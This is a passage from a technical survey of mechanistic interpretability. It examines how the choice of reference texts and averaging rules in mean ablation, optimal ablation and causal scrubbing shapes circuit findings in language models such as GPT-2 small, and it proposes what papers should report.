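The last term is everything that distinguishes one position from another, including the position itself, which the compiled model in the previous section needed. A pooled mean erases all of it, which exposes a signal in the duplicate token head that the position-wise mean would have hidden, but causes damage unrelated to names when the head tracks grammar.

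The first token can distort pooled means because massive activations often occur there. Suppose an activation is 2,500 at the first token and 0.2 at all others. Its pooled mean is about 192 over 13-token prompts and 2.7 over 1,000-token pages. Neither value is close to the activation at any position, and they differ only because the texts differ in length. Leaving the first token out of both the average and the ablation avoids this problem.

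Position-wise means require each position to play the same role in every reference prompt. Naganna and colleagues met this requirement partly by using models whose tokenizers store every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. A tokenizer that split numbers into digits would put the plus signs in 7 + 45 and 127 + 45 at different positions. Because the three formats differ in length, they counted positions backwards from the final token, where the model produces the answer, and used the same alignment when inserting the averages.

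They then replaced the late-layer MLP neurons outside the proposed circuit with these averages at every token position. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought the score close to the full model's, and keeping shared neurons worked better than keeping the same number of random ones. The shared and random runs used the same averages, so the averages alone can't explain the difference. Testing whether the alignment itself mattered would require another run with pooled means.

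Matching token positions across prompts by counting from the end works best near the end. Two word problems may finish with the same phrase but differ in the middle, so the token 20 places from the end may be a number in one and a verb in the other. Labelling tokens by their role is more flexible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* replaces activations at tokens such as the last token of the answer and the line break after it, wherever they fall in the text.

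*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends this idea to whole prompts. It divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The paper uses the spans to combine connection scores across examples. A researcher could also use them to define averages, but would have to decide whether "Black" and "Plague" should each receive the average for the whole span.

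### Mixed templates and padding

Keeping a separate average for each template, as Wang and colleagues did, also leaves fewer prompts for each average. With 100 prompts over 15 templates, the sampling error in the mean of S has a variance of 1.35 when each template has its own average, and 0.09 when all templates share one. The shared average has an additional error equal to the difference between the overall mean and the template's own mean. Separate averages come closer to the true activations only if the template means vary with a standard deviation above about 1.1. With 1,500 prompts, the threshold falls to 0.3. Separate averages are therefore a good choice when prompts are plentiful. They can be a poor one when prompts are scarce, which is mainly a problem for natural text, because more prompts are easy to generate from a template.

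Prompts of unequal length also need padding, which is filler tokens that let the model process them in one batch. If the code doesn't exclude these tokens, they become part of the average. In a batch with equal numbers of 10-token and 20-token prompts, a quarter of all positions are filler. Padding on the right aligns the prompts by their first tokens, while padding on the left aligns them by their last, so the padding side can determine which tokens a position-wise mean combines. Even with the filler excluded, only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so the averages there may rest on very few examples. One remedy is to use the pooled mean at positions with too few examples.

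### Why changing the corpus usually changes the position rule

The tenth token of a web page has no fixed grammatical role. It may be a name, a comma or part of a menu, and if the sample splits long documents into pieces, it may come from the middle of a sentence. A position-wise mean over web text can therefore preserve information about position, but not about grammatical role. For this reason, researchers who switch from task prompts to web text also tend to switch from position-wise to pooled means, so their comparison changes both the dataset and the averaging method.

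The duplicate token head shows how misleading this can be. Suppose its output averages 0.3 over all tokens in a set of web pages and 0.1 at the tenth token of short web snippets, where few words have repeated yet. The table shows what happens at the repeated name, where the head normally writes 5.

| Reference texts | Position rule | Replacement | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI sentences | Position-wise | 5 | 0 |
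| IOI sentences | Pooled | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Web text | Position-wise | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Web text | Pooled | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The head appears irrelevant in the first row and essential in the last. Pooling the IOI sentences produces almost the same change without a new corpus, so a researcher who compared only those two rows might wrongly credit the web text. Switching the corpus changes the removed signal by only 0.1 with pooled means but by 4.9 with position-wise means, so the size of the corpus effect depends on the position rule.

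Using pooled means for both corpora would keep the averaging rule constant, but the texts would also have to be the same length. Otherwise, first tokens would make up a thirteenth of one average and perhaps a thousandth of the other.

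## Is there one correct reference distribution, and do other ablations avoid the choice?

No reference distribution is correct for every question, though a precise question rules out most candidates. Two of the main alternatives to mean ablation also require a choice of texts. Optimal ablation needs them to compute the loss, and causal scrubbing needs them to sample activations. Zero ablation needs no texts, but zero is an arbitrary value unless the model has learned to treat it as a missing value.

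### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts, because the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation for researchers who take that for granted. Their compiled model supports this argument, since the same prompts gave two different correct circuits depending on the ablation.

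In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that replacing activations with their mean over web text should remove the expectation of a name about as well as replacing them with zeros. The researchers agreed that their wording was imprecise. Their example depends on whether the replacement contains the expectation of a name, and both zeros and some means lack it.

Another reader argued that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation. This seems partly right. Suppose the question is which components make GPT-2 small expect a name after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Replacing activations with zeros or with their means over web pages erases that expectation, but also much of the grammar and context, so the ablation will flag components that have nothing to do with names. A better reference would be sentences like "When John and Mary went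 to the store, John was looking for", which keep the names, the repetition and the final word but usually continue with a thing instead of a person.

The reference texts should therefore share everything with the task prompts except the property in question, as ABC prompts do when that property is the repeated name. Several distributions may still fit. For example, if the question is how the model picks the right name, ABC prompts could either keep the original objects or randomise them.

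The claim that the ablation defines the task is also too strong if taken literally, because every ablation result would then be right about the task it defined. If replacing an activation with a constant pushes later layers into a range they never encounter in normal use, the lost accuracy results from the choice of constant and doesn't measure performance on any task a researcher meant to study.

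### The best possible constant

Optimal ablation is meant to separate the damage caused by a bad constant from the damage caused by losing the component. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do on a task without the component. They require total ablation, which means that the replacement carries no information about the prompt. Zeros, means and activations from independently chosen prompts all qualify. An activation from the matching ABC prompt doesn't qualify, because that prompt shares the original's template and so reveals part of the original's content.

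Let $M_a(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and let $L$ measure how far this is from the intact model's output $M(x)$. The expected loss over task prompts, and the optimal constant, are

$$\ell_T(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,[L(M_a(x), M(x))], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, \ell_T(a)$$

By definition, $\ell_T(a^*) \le \ell_T(c)$ for every constant $c$, including the mean over any reference distribution. A random replacement $A$ drawn independently of the prompt can't have a lower expected loss either, because that loss is an average of values of $\ell_T(A)$, none of which is below $\ell_T(a^*)$. So no total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant.

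The loss under the mean of a reference distribution $D$ then splits into two parts:

$$\ell_T(\mu_D) = \ell_T(a^*) + \big[\ell_T(\mu_D) - \ell_T(a^*)\big]$$

The first part is the damage that no constant can avoid. The bracketed term is the excess damage caused by using $\mu_D$ instead of a better constant, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The first part is the same for a task mean and a general-text mean, so any difference between their losses on the task is a difference in excess damage.

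Li and Janson measured the excess for the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from swapping in activations from the corresponding ABC prompt.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with ABC swaps |
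|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation on another IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Activation on the matching ABC prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant causes a third of the loss that the IOI mean causes, but averaged over all components, it causes less than a tenth. So the choice of constant must account for an especially large part of the loss in the components with the highest losses under mean ablation. A researcher would normally single out these components as important.

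The two rows for means differ almost only in their reference prompts. Moving from IOI to ABC prompts raised the average loss by less than 2% and barely affected the correlation with ABC swaps. The difference is small, despite Wang and colleagues' reasons for preferring ABC prompts, because these averages combine different templates at each token position. The repeated name falls at a given position in only some of the prompts, so averaging over IOI prompts already dilutes the repetition signal, and switching to an ABC average removes little more. Similar average losses could also conceal large changes in a few heads. Both sets of prompts come from the same templates, so the comparison doesn't show what a web-text mean would do.

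Li and Janson take the high correlation in the last row as evidence that optimal ablation mostly measures lost information, because swaps between nearly identical prompts insert little that conflicts with the rest of the text. This is reasonable support, but it relies on ABC swaps as the standard for judging optimal ablation. A researcher studying how the model recognises the task would not want a measure that agrees with ABC swaps.

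### Whole circuits under optimal ablation

The choice of replacement also has a large effect on circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits separately under each kind of ablation. Among circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under ABC swaps, 62% less than under means and 88% less than under activations from other IOI prompts. Optimal ablation had the lowest loss even though it used a single constant for all token positions after the first, while the other replacements varied by position.

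Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on the Greater-Than task. Here the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with two digits that make the second year later than the first. For the swaps, the researchers changed the first year to end in "01", so that almost any continuation would be valid. Activations from other prompts did relatively little harm on Greater-Than, where all prompts share one template, and much more on IOI, where two prompts can differ at nearly every token. This supports the view that much of the damage from sampled activations comes from words that conflict with the surrounding text.

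The hand-found circuits also looked better under optimal ablation. With optimal ablation, the search found circuits with the same number of connections as the hand-found ones but 29% less loss on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. With the other ablations, it found circuits that were smaller than the hand-found ones and had 84% to 85% less loss on IOI and 70% to 84% less on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that people who studied these circuits carefully had probably found the important components, and that the other ablations made their circuits look worse than they were.

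Another explanation is that the fitted constants help almost any sensible circuit. The search gives each component its own constant, which for GPT-2 small means more than 18,000 adjustable numbers. With so many, fitting the constants could recover some of the performance that would otherwise require choosing the right connections. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The weight-sparse replication gives some reason for doubt, since pruning found a circuit there even for a nonsense rule. But that experiment used zeros instead of fitted constants, so it shows only that a search over components can find such a circuit.

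The replacement also affected where a larger model seemed to recall facts. Causal tracing hides the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns. Earlier researchers hid the subject by adding random noise. Li and Janson instead replaced its tokens with a constant in GPT-2 XL, fitting the constant on 60% of the prompts and testing on the rest. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak under noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. This sharper contrast makes the later layers easier to identify. However, noise leaves some information about the subject in place, so the two methods differ in more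 than the quality of the replacement.

### Where the distribution comes back in

The optimal constant depends on the texts researchers use to compute the loss. In a linear model with squared error, it is the mean over those texts. The neuron from the earlier example averages 4.0 over IOI sentences and 0.5 over web pages, so in such a model its optimal constant would be 4.0 for IOI, 0.5 for web text and 2.25 for an equal mixture. Researchers who use optimal ablation therefore still have to choose a corpus, but for computing the loss instead of the average.

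The guarantee also applies only when both constants are evaluated on the same texts with the same loss. A constant fitted to web pages can raise the loss on IOI prompts more than the IOI mean does. Comparing the ablated model's output with the correct answers instead of with the intact model's output could also change which constant is best. In practice, gradient descent only approximates the best constant, and a constant fitted to a small sample may not be the best for new prompts.

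Optimal ablation, like a task mean, hides anything a component does identically on every task prompt. The duplicate token head from the earlier example writes 5 at every repeated name, so the optimal constant at that position is 5 and the loss is zero. Fitting the constant to an equal mixture of IOI and ABC sentences would expose the head. It writes 5 in half of the sentences and 0 in the rest, so the best constant under squared error is 2.5, which is off by 2.5 in every sentence.

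Optimal ablation is therefore a good candidate for the standard measure of how much a model relies on what varies across a chosen set of texts, but it has no particular advantage for questions about what those texts have in common. Li and Janson also note that it can't remove all the damage from misleading content, because some components may have no neutral value. If every output a head can produce carries specific information to later layers, even the best constant will give those layers wrong information on some prompts.

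### Sampling real activations

Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a stricter test of an explanation. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the test has two requirements. First, if two activations of a node mean the same thing under the explanation, swapping one for the other must not affect performance. For example, if a neuron supposedly shows only whether a variable holds a string, every activation that means "string" should work equally well in every prompt where the variable holds one. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, any activation it takes on the pretraining data must be an acceptable replacement.

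Fixing irrelevant nodes at their pretraining mean tests a weaker version of the second requirement, because it tries one value per node instead of many. Gao and colleagues answer three objections that Chan and colleagues made to mean ablation.

Mean ablation can put the model in a state that no real text produces. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then an unusual state should hurt performance far more often than it helps. An experiment on a toy network complicates the first claim. Two candidate circuits had matched the full network equally well. Setting the nodes outside them to values within their normal range had little effect on the network, but values far outside that range broke the match for both circuits. So a node can be harmless within its normal range and harmful beyond it, and a poor score under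 a mean far outside that range doesn't prove that the circuit is missing anything.

Chan and colleagues also objected that mean ablation has unpredictable effects on measured performance. Gao and colleagues accept that this may add noise and lower the average score, but they doubt that it makes circuits look better than they are. Their doubt is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance but less convincing for one found by pruning, because pruning may select a rare combination of nodes that happens to benefit from an unusual state.

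The remaining objection is that later layers may need the variation that an average removes. Gao and colleagues say that their separate test, in which ablating the circuit ruins the task, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The test shows that the nodes inside the circuit matter, but it doesn't directly show that later layers can do without the variation removed from the nodes outside it.

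Gao and colleagues also admit that in early results, a test that replaces irrelevant nodes with samples from the pretraining data was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They maintain that using means reduces faithfulness only slightly, but say that full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing. When they tested the other requirement by restricting each node to two values, their circuits met it on some tasks but not others.

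There are two ways to interpret the difficulty with samples. The circuits may leave out nodes that matter, or sampling may add more disturbance than a small circuit can withstand. Sampling certainly adds some. With a mean from distribution $D$, the expected squared change in an activation is the task variance plus the squared shift. With an independent sample from $D$, it also includes the variance within $D$:

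$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(x)-a(d)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,\|a(x)-\mu_T\|^2 + \|\mu_T-\mu_D\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{d\sim D}\,\|a(d)-\mu_D\|^2$$

Head S from the two-head example writes +3 or −3, so the expected squared change in its output over the task is 9 when the mean replaces it and 18 when samples do. Li and Janson's figures imply that the best IOI circuit with 1,000 connections had about three times as much loss under sampling as under means, although both replacements came from the same prompts. The result on Gao and colleagues' models could therefore reflect added noise, missing nodes or both.

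Sampling also needs a distribution. Samples from ABC prompts, IOI prompts and web pages preserve different things, just as their means do. A sample can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Suppose that head S alone decides between the two names. A sample either leaves the logit difference at 6 or reverses it to −6, with equal probability, whereas the mean makes it 0. With samples, the model is right half of the time, as it would be by guessing, but its cross-entropy loss averages 3.0, compared with 0.69 for the mean, because it is confidently wrong on the other half of the prompts.

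In the discussion of Miller and colleagues' paper, a reader suggested that mean ablation and single samples are both low-compute approximations of the model's average output over all possible replacements. In the example with head S, averaging the probabilities over many samples gives each name 50%, as the mean does, but averaging the losses still gives 3.0. Researchers who sample many times therefore also need to say whether they average the outputs or the scores.

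Samples don't fully solve the problem of unrealistic states either. Li and Janson point out that the activations inside a model nearly determine one another, so you can usually infer a neuron's value from the rest of its layer. A head's output from another prompt is realistic by itself, but not in combination with the model's other activations on the current prompt. Sampling the activations of all excluded nodes from the same text keeps them consistent with each other, but they can still conflict with the circuit's activations.

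### When ablated parts cancel out

Replacing every node outside a circuit at once is also a problem because the effects can cancel. Suppose replacing node P lowers the logit difference by 3 and replacing node Q raises it by 3. Replacing both leaves the score unchanged, so a circuit without them looks complete even though the model depends on each. In a large network, some combinations of replacements will cancel in a way that produces the right answer.

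The weight-sparse replication contains a likely example of a mechanism created by ablation. When the original model chose between "he" and "she", one of its attention heads attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, that head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still gave the right answer because the nodes it kept responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, a method that was not available to the original model. Earlier work on images showed that choosing which parts of a network to keep can give good performance even when the weights are random.

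Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, have proposed a stricter test. They ablate a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit and leave the others running. If the circuit is enough, performance should hold up for any subset. With P and Q, two of the four possible subsets change the logit difference by 3, so the cancellation no longer hides the dependence. However, each subset's error has to be scored separately, because the changes of +3 and −3 cancel when averaged over the four subsets.

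A random subset may still miss a rare but damaging combination. In the adversarial version, an optimiser searches for the most harmful subset. It gives each excluded node an adjustable setting between intact and ablated, then changes the settings by gradient ascent to raise the loss. The researchers say that this also removes the need to fix the normalisation scale, which the replication did in one test. Fixing it made circuits generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so a substitute would be useful.

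An adversary can also break a faithful circuit by accumulating small effects. Suppose a model has 1,000 irrelevant nodes, and ablating a single node raises the logit difference by 0.01 for half of them and lowers it by 0.01 for the rest. Ablating a random subset that includes each node with probability one half typically changes the logit difference by about 0.16. An adversary that ablates only the 500 nodes that lower it reduces it by 5, which is more than GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI.

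To limit this, the researchers make the adversary choose one subset for an entire batch of prompts. This helps when a node's effect is noise that changes direction from prompt to prompt, because the noise averages out over the batch. It does little against a mean shift, which can push the score in the same direction on every prompt. An adversarial test with general-text means would therefore probably be more sensitive to the reference distribution than ordinary ablation is. The test also needs replacement values for the ablated nodes, and the proposal doesn't specify whether to use zeros or means.

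An attack can succeed by ablating only one of two excluded components that counteract each other in the intact model. This refutes the claim that neither component affects the output, but not the claim that their combined contribution is unimportant. Gradient ascent can also fail to find the worst subset, so a circuit can pass this demanding test and still be incomplete.

### The same problem in feature attribution

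Researchers faced a similar choice in feature attribution, which explains a model's predictions by its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. According to Li and Janson, many of the ablations now applied to internal components, including zeros, means, noise and resampling, first appeared in this field. Some feature attribution methods compare an input with a fixed reference input, or baseline. Others use Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a feature over all combinations of the other features. Researchers who use Shapley values still have to choose what replaces a removed feature, and they often draw the replacement from a set of background data.

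Different baselines can all be right, as a simple linear credit model illustrates. The model adds an applicant's savings to twice their income, so an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 1 scores 11. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the reference value. In a linear model, this is also the feature's Shapley value.

| Reference | Reference income and savings | Reference score | Contribution of income | Contribution of savings |
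|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 3 and 4 | 10 | +4 | −3 |
| Average of approved applicants | 6 and 2 | 14 | −2 | −1 |

Income raises the applicant's score from 10 to 11 in the first comparison and lowers it from 14 to 11 in the second. Neither result is the contribution of income in general, because this kind of attribution always explains a difference between two cases.

This reading also fits the choice of reference texts for mean ablation. With an ABC mean, the researcher asks why the model strongly prefers Mary to John when it would have no clear preference if no name were repeated. With a web-text mean, the question is closer to why the model treats this sentence differently from ordinary text. A component can matter for one contrast and not the other, so the two rankings can disagree without either being wrong.

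The analogy is weaker for the replacement value. A lender can pick another applicant and ask why the two scores differ, but the average activation over many prompts may not occur on any prompt. If it doesn't, comparing an activation with the average contrasts two vectors rather than two inputs the model could receive. Activations from a single real prompt give a clearer contrast, but the result then depends on the peculiarities of that prompt.

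In feature attribution, researchers can avoid impossible inputs by sampling a missing feature conditional on the others, for example by filling in a pixel from the patch around it. This method fails almost completely inside a model. If the other neurons in a layer nearly determine a neuron's activation, sampling it conditional on them will return almost the original value. The ablated model would behave normally, and the neuron would look unimportant even if the model relied on it heavily.

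Another remedy is to train the model to recognise a missing value. Dropout does this by setting random activations to zero during training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Zero ablation then measures the loss of information without any reference texts. Li and Janson point out that retraining changes the model researchers wanted to explain, and that dropout encourages it to spread the same computation over many components. Each component then looks less important because others can compensate when it is ablated.

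## What should a paper report so that its results can be compared?

Several reference distributions can suit the same task, so readers need to know which one a paper used and how the researchers computed the average. Existing guidance covers most parts of an ablation in detail but largely omits these details.

### Existing guidance

Miller and colleagues offer probably the most detailed scheme. They describe an ablation by six choices:

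- granularity, which is the size of the parts, such as heads, neurons or learned features
- component type, which is whether the researcher replaces a part's output for the whole model, for one later part that reads it, or along a single path from input to output
- value, which can be zeros, noise, a mean or an activation from another prompt
- token positions, either all of them or only those that the circuit doesn't specify
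- direction, which is whether the researcher removes information from a run on the original prompt or restores it in a run on an altered one
- set, which is either the circuit or everything outside it

Two studies can match on all six entries in the scheme and still use different reference distributions. If someone repeated Wang and colleagues' IOI test with averages over web pages, the six entries would be the same. Miller and colleagues apply the scheme to seven published studies and note whether single activations came from original or altered prompts, but for Wang and colleagues, who used averages, they write only "Mean".

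Only the scheme has this omission. For their own experiments, they specify a mean over 100 ABC prompts and discuss the effect of sample size. In the online discussion of the paper, the reader who brought up web text also pointed out that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is named, and one of the researchers agreed.

Other guides from the same period focus on different choices. Heimersheim and Nanda do not specify a dataset in their guide. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda also published recommendations in 2024, in work that, according to Miller and colleagues, compares single activations with noise, and logit differences with probabilities.

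The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many of the choices in advance. It supplies tasks, separate training and test prompts, and altered versions of each prompt. For IOI, no two splits share a template, name, place or object. The benchmark tests each search method on the circuits that the method finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from the altered prompts. One of its two scores is the area between the resulting faithfulness curve and a perfect 1, so lower is better.

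This makes search methods comparable, but it doesn't show how to report a mean, because the benchmark never scores with means. It also tends to favour searches that use the same replacement as the scoring. The table shows one method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, with three different replacements. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and gives the probability that the method ranks a random connection from that circuit above a random one from outside it.

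| Replacement during the search | Distance from perfect faithfulness, IOI in GPT-2 small | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the partner prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| None (random scores) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Searching with partner prompts gives by far the best faithfulness in GPT-2 small but the worst recovery of the known circuit of the three replacements. Mueller and colleagues expected partner prompts to do well on faithfulness because the search then resembles the test. The gap in recovery is small and comes from one model. The gap in faithfulness also varies. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, means and partner prompts both score 0.18. Still, a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a replacement is right for other purposes.

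Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2025 that circuit metrics were "largely not standardized". No standard for reporting reference distributions seems to be in general use either, and Kousar and Zia still noted the omission in 2026.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines its mean at each token position as the average over all corrupted inputs of the target task that are long enough to reach that position. Positions beyond the longest corrupted input get the average over all positions. Another team could program most of this from the definition, but it omits how many corrupted inputs go into the average and whether they are versions of the 1,000 examples used to find the circuits or the 200 used to test them.

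### What a loose label can cost

In their table of earlier studies, Miller and colleagues list the original work on athletes and their sports as using resample ablation, but in their online summary of the paper they write that the original work used mean ablation. The difference matters for this task because the proposed circuit scored 0% with single activations but much higher with means.

The online version is more plausible, because researchers are unlikely to have presented a circuit that scored 0% on their own test. But even the correct label wouldn't be enough to predict the result. Miller and colleagues always took the single activations from an athlete in a different sport. If the original researchers had instead drawn athletes at random from three equally common sports, a third of the replacements would have come from the right sport. A fully ablated model would then probably have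 scored about 33%, as it does with means. A paper that uses resample ablation should therefore report how it sampled the replacements, just as one that uses mean ablation should report the corpus it averaged over.

### A minimum record

These ten items are a proposal based on problems in the studies discussed so far, not an existing standard. Most papers could cover them in a paragraph and a small data file.

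- The corpus and its version, or the code and random seed for generated prompts. "Web text" could mean OpenWebText or FineWeb-Edu, which contain different kinds of pages. For altered prompts, the paper should list everything that was changed, since an ABC prompt with a new object erases more than one with only new names.
- Any filters. Researchers often drop prompts that the model gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues do in one part of their benchmark. An average over the remaining prompts may favour right answers in a way that the full set would not.
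- The number of prompts and tokens in each average. A total is not enough if the prompts are divided among templates.
- The position rule. This includes the treatment of padding, the first token and positions that few prompts reach, all of which can change an average without any change of corpus.
- The point of measurement in the model. A mean taken before a nonlinear step such as a ReLU has a different effect from one taken after it.
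- The separation between reference and test data. A test prompt that contributes to its own replacement keeps part of its signal. For generated prompts, the paper should also say whether the two sets share names, numbers or templates.
- The treatment of normalisation layers. After an ablation, the model can recompute the scale of the residual stream, or the researcher can hold it at its original value. Holding it fixed made circuits much larger in the replication with weight-sparse models.
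- Any recalibration. If researchers fit a correction to the ablated model's output, they should describe the correction, name the prompts they fitted it on and report the score without it. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much damage from the constants the correction has hidden.
- The metric, including the order of averaging and the spread across prompts.
- The mean vectors themselves, as a file. Other researchers could then insert exactly the same constants, even if they can't obtain the texts.

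A faithfulness score can change considerably depending on whether a paper averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

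They also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can average near 100% because scores far above and far below 100% balance out, so they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. A paper comparing reference distributions should report both too, because a circuit can have the same average score under two distributions but fail on different prompts under each.

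The file of means can be small. For GPT-2 small, one pooled mean for each attention head and MLP block takes 18,432 numbers if the heads are measured before their output matrices, or about 74 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Separate means at each position in 15 templates of 20 tokens would take about 22 megabytes. Readers could also use the file to answer many questions that the paper's text leaves open, although they couldn't tell from it whether the test prompts were included in the average.

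For a web-text mean, the part of the record about the average could be as short as this invented example:

> We averaged each head's output, before its output matrix, over 2,000 pages from the named release of OpenWebText. We took the first 128 tokens of each page, skipped shorter pages and left out the first token of each page. We used one mean per head for all positions. No page contains a test prompt. The model recomputed its normalisation scales after each ablation, and we did not recalibrate the output. The means are in the attached file.

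### The record for two published studies

The table fills in the record for the IOI test and for the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. "Not given" means the item is missing from Miller and colleagues' account of the IOI test or from Gao and colleagues' description of their method.

| Item | IOI test | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and version | ABC prompts from 15 templates | Pretraining data, which is Python code generated by two GPT-4 base models |
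| Filters | Not given | Not given |
| Prompts and tokens per average | About seven prompts per template | Not given |
| Position rule | One mean per token position | Apparently one mean for all positions |
| Point of measurement | Output of each attention head | After each normalisation step, after queries, keys and values, after each MLP activation, and at the end of each block |
| Separation from test data | Names drawn independently of the test prompt, but from the same templates | Means from pretraining data, tests on handwritten tasks |
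| Normalisation | Not given | Some activations replaced just after it, but no word on holding the scale fixed |
| Recalibration | Not given | Scale and shift fitted to the final logits |
| Metric | Average logit difference as a share of the full model's | Number of connections needed to reach a task loss of 0.15 |
| Mean vectors | Not given | Not listed with the released weights, circuits and viewing code |

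Some of these gaps are probably harmless. Generated ABC prompts may need no filter, and a logit difference can be read without recalibration. The unreported number of tokens for the weight-sparse models could matter more. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, it will be active on about ten tokens in a sample of 100,000, and its estimated mean will depend heavily on which ten. With 100 million tokens, the error would be negligible.

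The corpus entry for the weight-sparse models should also say which pretraining data each model saw. The full data combines 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code with 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, but some of the smaller models saw only the simple part. "The mean over the pretraining distribution" can therefore refer to different distributions for different models in the same paper. Gao and colleagues also caution that they changed their settings over time, which makes numbers in different plots hard to compare.

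Differences in how much tuning went into each circuit also make results harder to compare. The researchers retuned the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning jobs each time, and this improved the results dramatically. For the circuit that counts nested brackets, they also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide cases where a model mixes several computations in the same place, although they think the redundancy was harmless here. Someone who switched to another reference distribution without repeating the tuning might find larger circuits simply because the settings suited the original mean.

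Even with the record filled in, the two studies aren't comparable. They differ in almost every row, so a difference between their circuits can't be attributed to the reference distribution. But another researcher can use the record to see which rows to hold constant when changing the corpus.

### A sensitivity test

The record doesn't show whether the choice of corpus affected a result. To find out, researchers could repeat their main ablations with a task mean, a general-text mean and zeros. They should keep the test prompts, metric and position rule the same, and use texts of similar length for the two means. Papers could then report how closely the component rankings agree, how much the top components overlap, and how much the scores vary when the reference set is resampled.

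*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* already includes part of this test, comparing replacement with zeros to replacement with a task mean. For each of 180 pairs of tasks, counted separately by model, the researchers measured how much accuracy one task lost when they ablated its own circuit or another task's. In circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 with either search method. In circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one search method and 0.80 with the other. This is good evidence that the choice between these two replacements matters little for the coarser circuits. The comparison doesn't cover general-text means, and it used the same circuits under both replacements.

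A correlation between results from two ablation methods is informative only if the results vary enough between circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, the gap between the damage to a circuit's own task and the damage to other tasks was close to zero under zero ablation and averaged only 1.6 percentage points under mean ablation. The researchers call the correlation between the two sets of gaps uninformative because the gaps hardly differed between circuits.

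A high rank correlation can also hide a complete change at the top. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose that switching from the task mean to the web-text mean moves the heads ranked 1 to 10 into places 11 to 20, moves the heads ranked 11 to 20 into places 1 to 10, and leaves the other 124 where they were. Twenty heads have each moved ten places, so the squared changes in rank add up to 2,000. Spearman's rank correlation is

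$$1-\frac{6\times 2000}{144\,(144^2-1)} \approx 0.996$$

The two rankings agree almost perfectly by this measure, but their top tens have no heads in common, so which heads a paper described as the ten most important would depend entirely on the ranking it used.

The overlap between the top components shows such a change. Suppose instead that the two top tens share seven heads. Together they contain 13 different heads, so the overlap is 7/13, or 54%. Two random sets of ten would share less than one head on average, so 54% is far above chance. But being above chance doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the corpus.

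If a task mean and a web-text mean give top tens with seven heads in common, their overlap is 7/13, or 54%. To judge whether the corpus made a difference, researchers need to compare this with the overlap between two samples from the same corpus. If task means from two samples of prompts give top tens with nine heads in common, their overlap is 9/11, or 82%, and the drop to 54% suggests an effect of the corpus. If the two samples also have only seven heads in common, the web text may have made no difference beyond noise. The comparison is worth repeating with both top tens and top twenties, because a cut-off that falls between two nearly equal heads can make a stable ranking look unstable.

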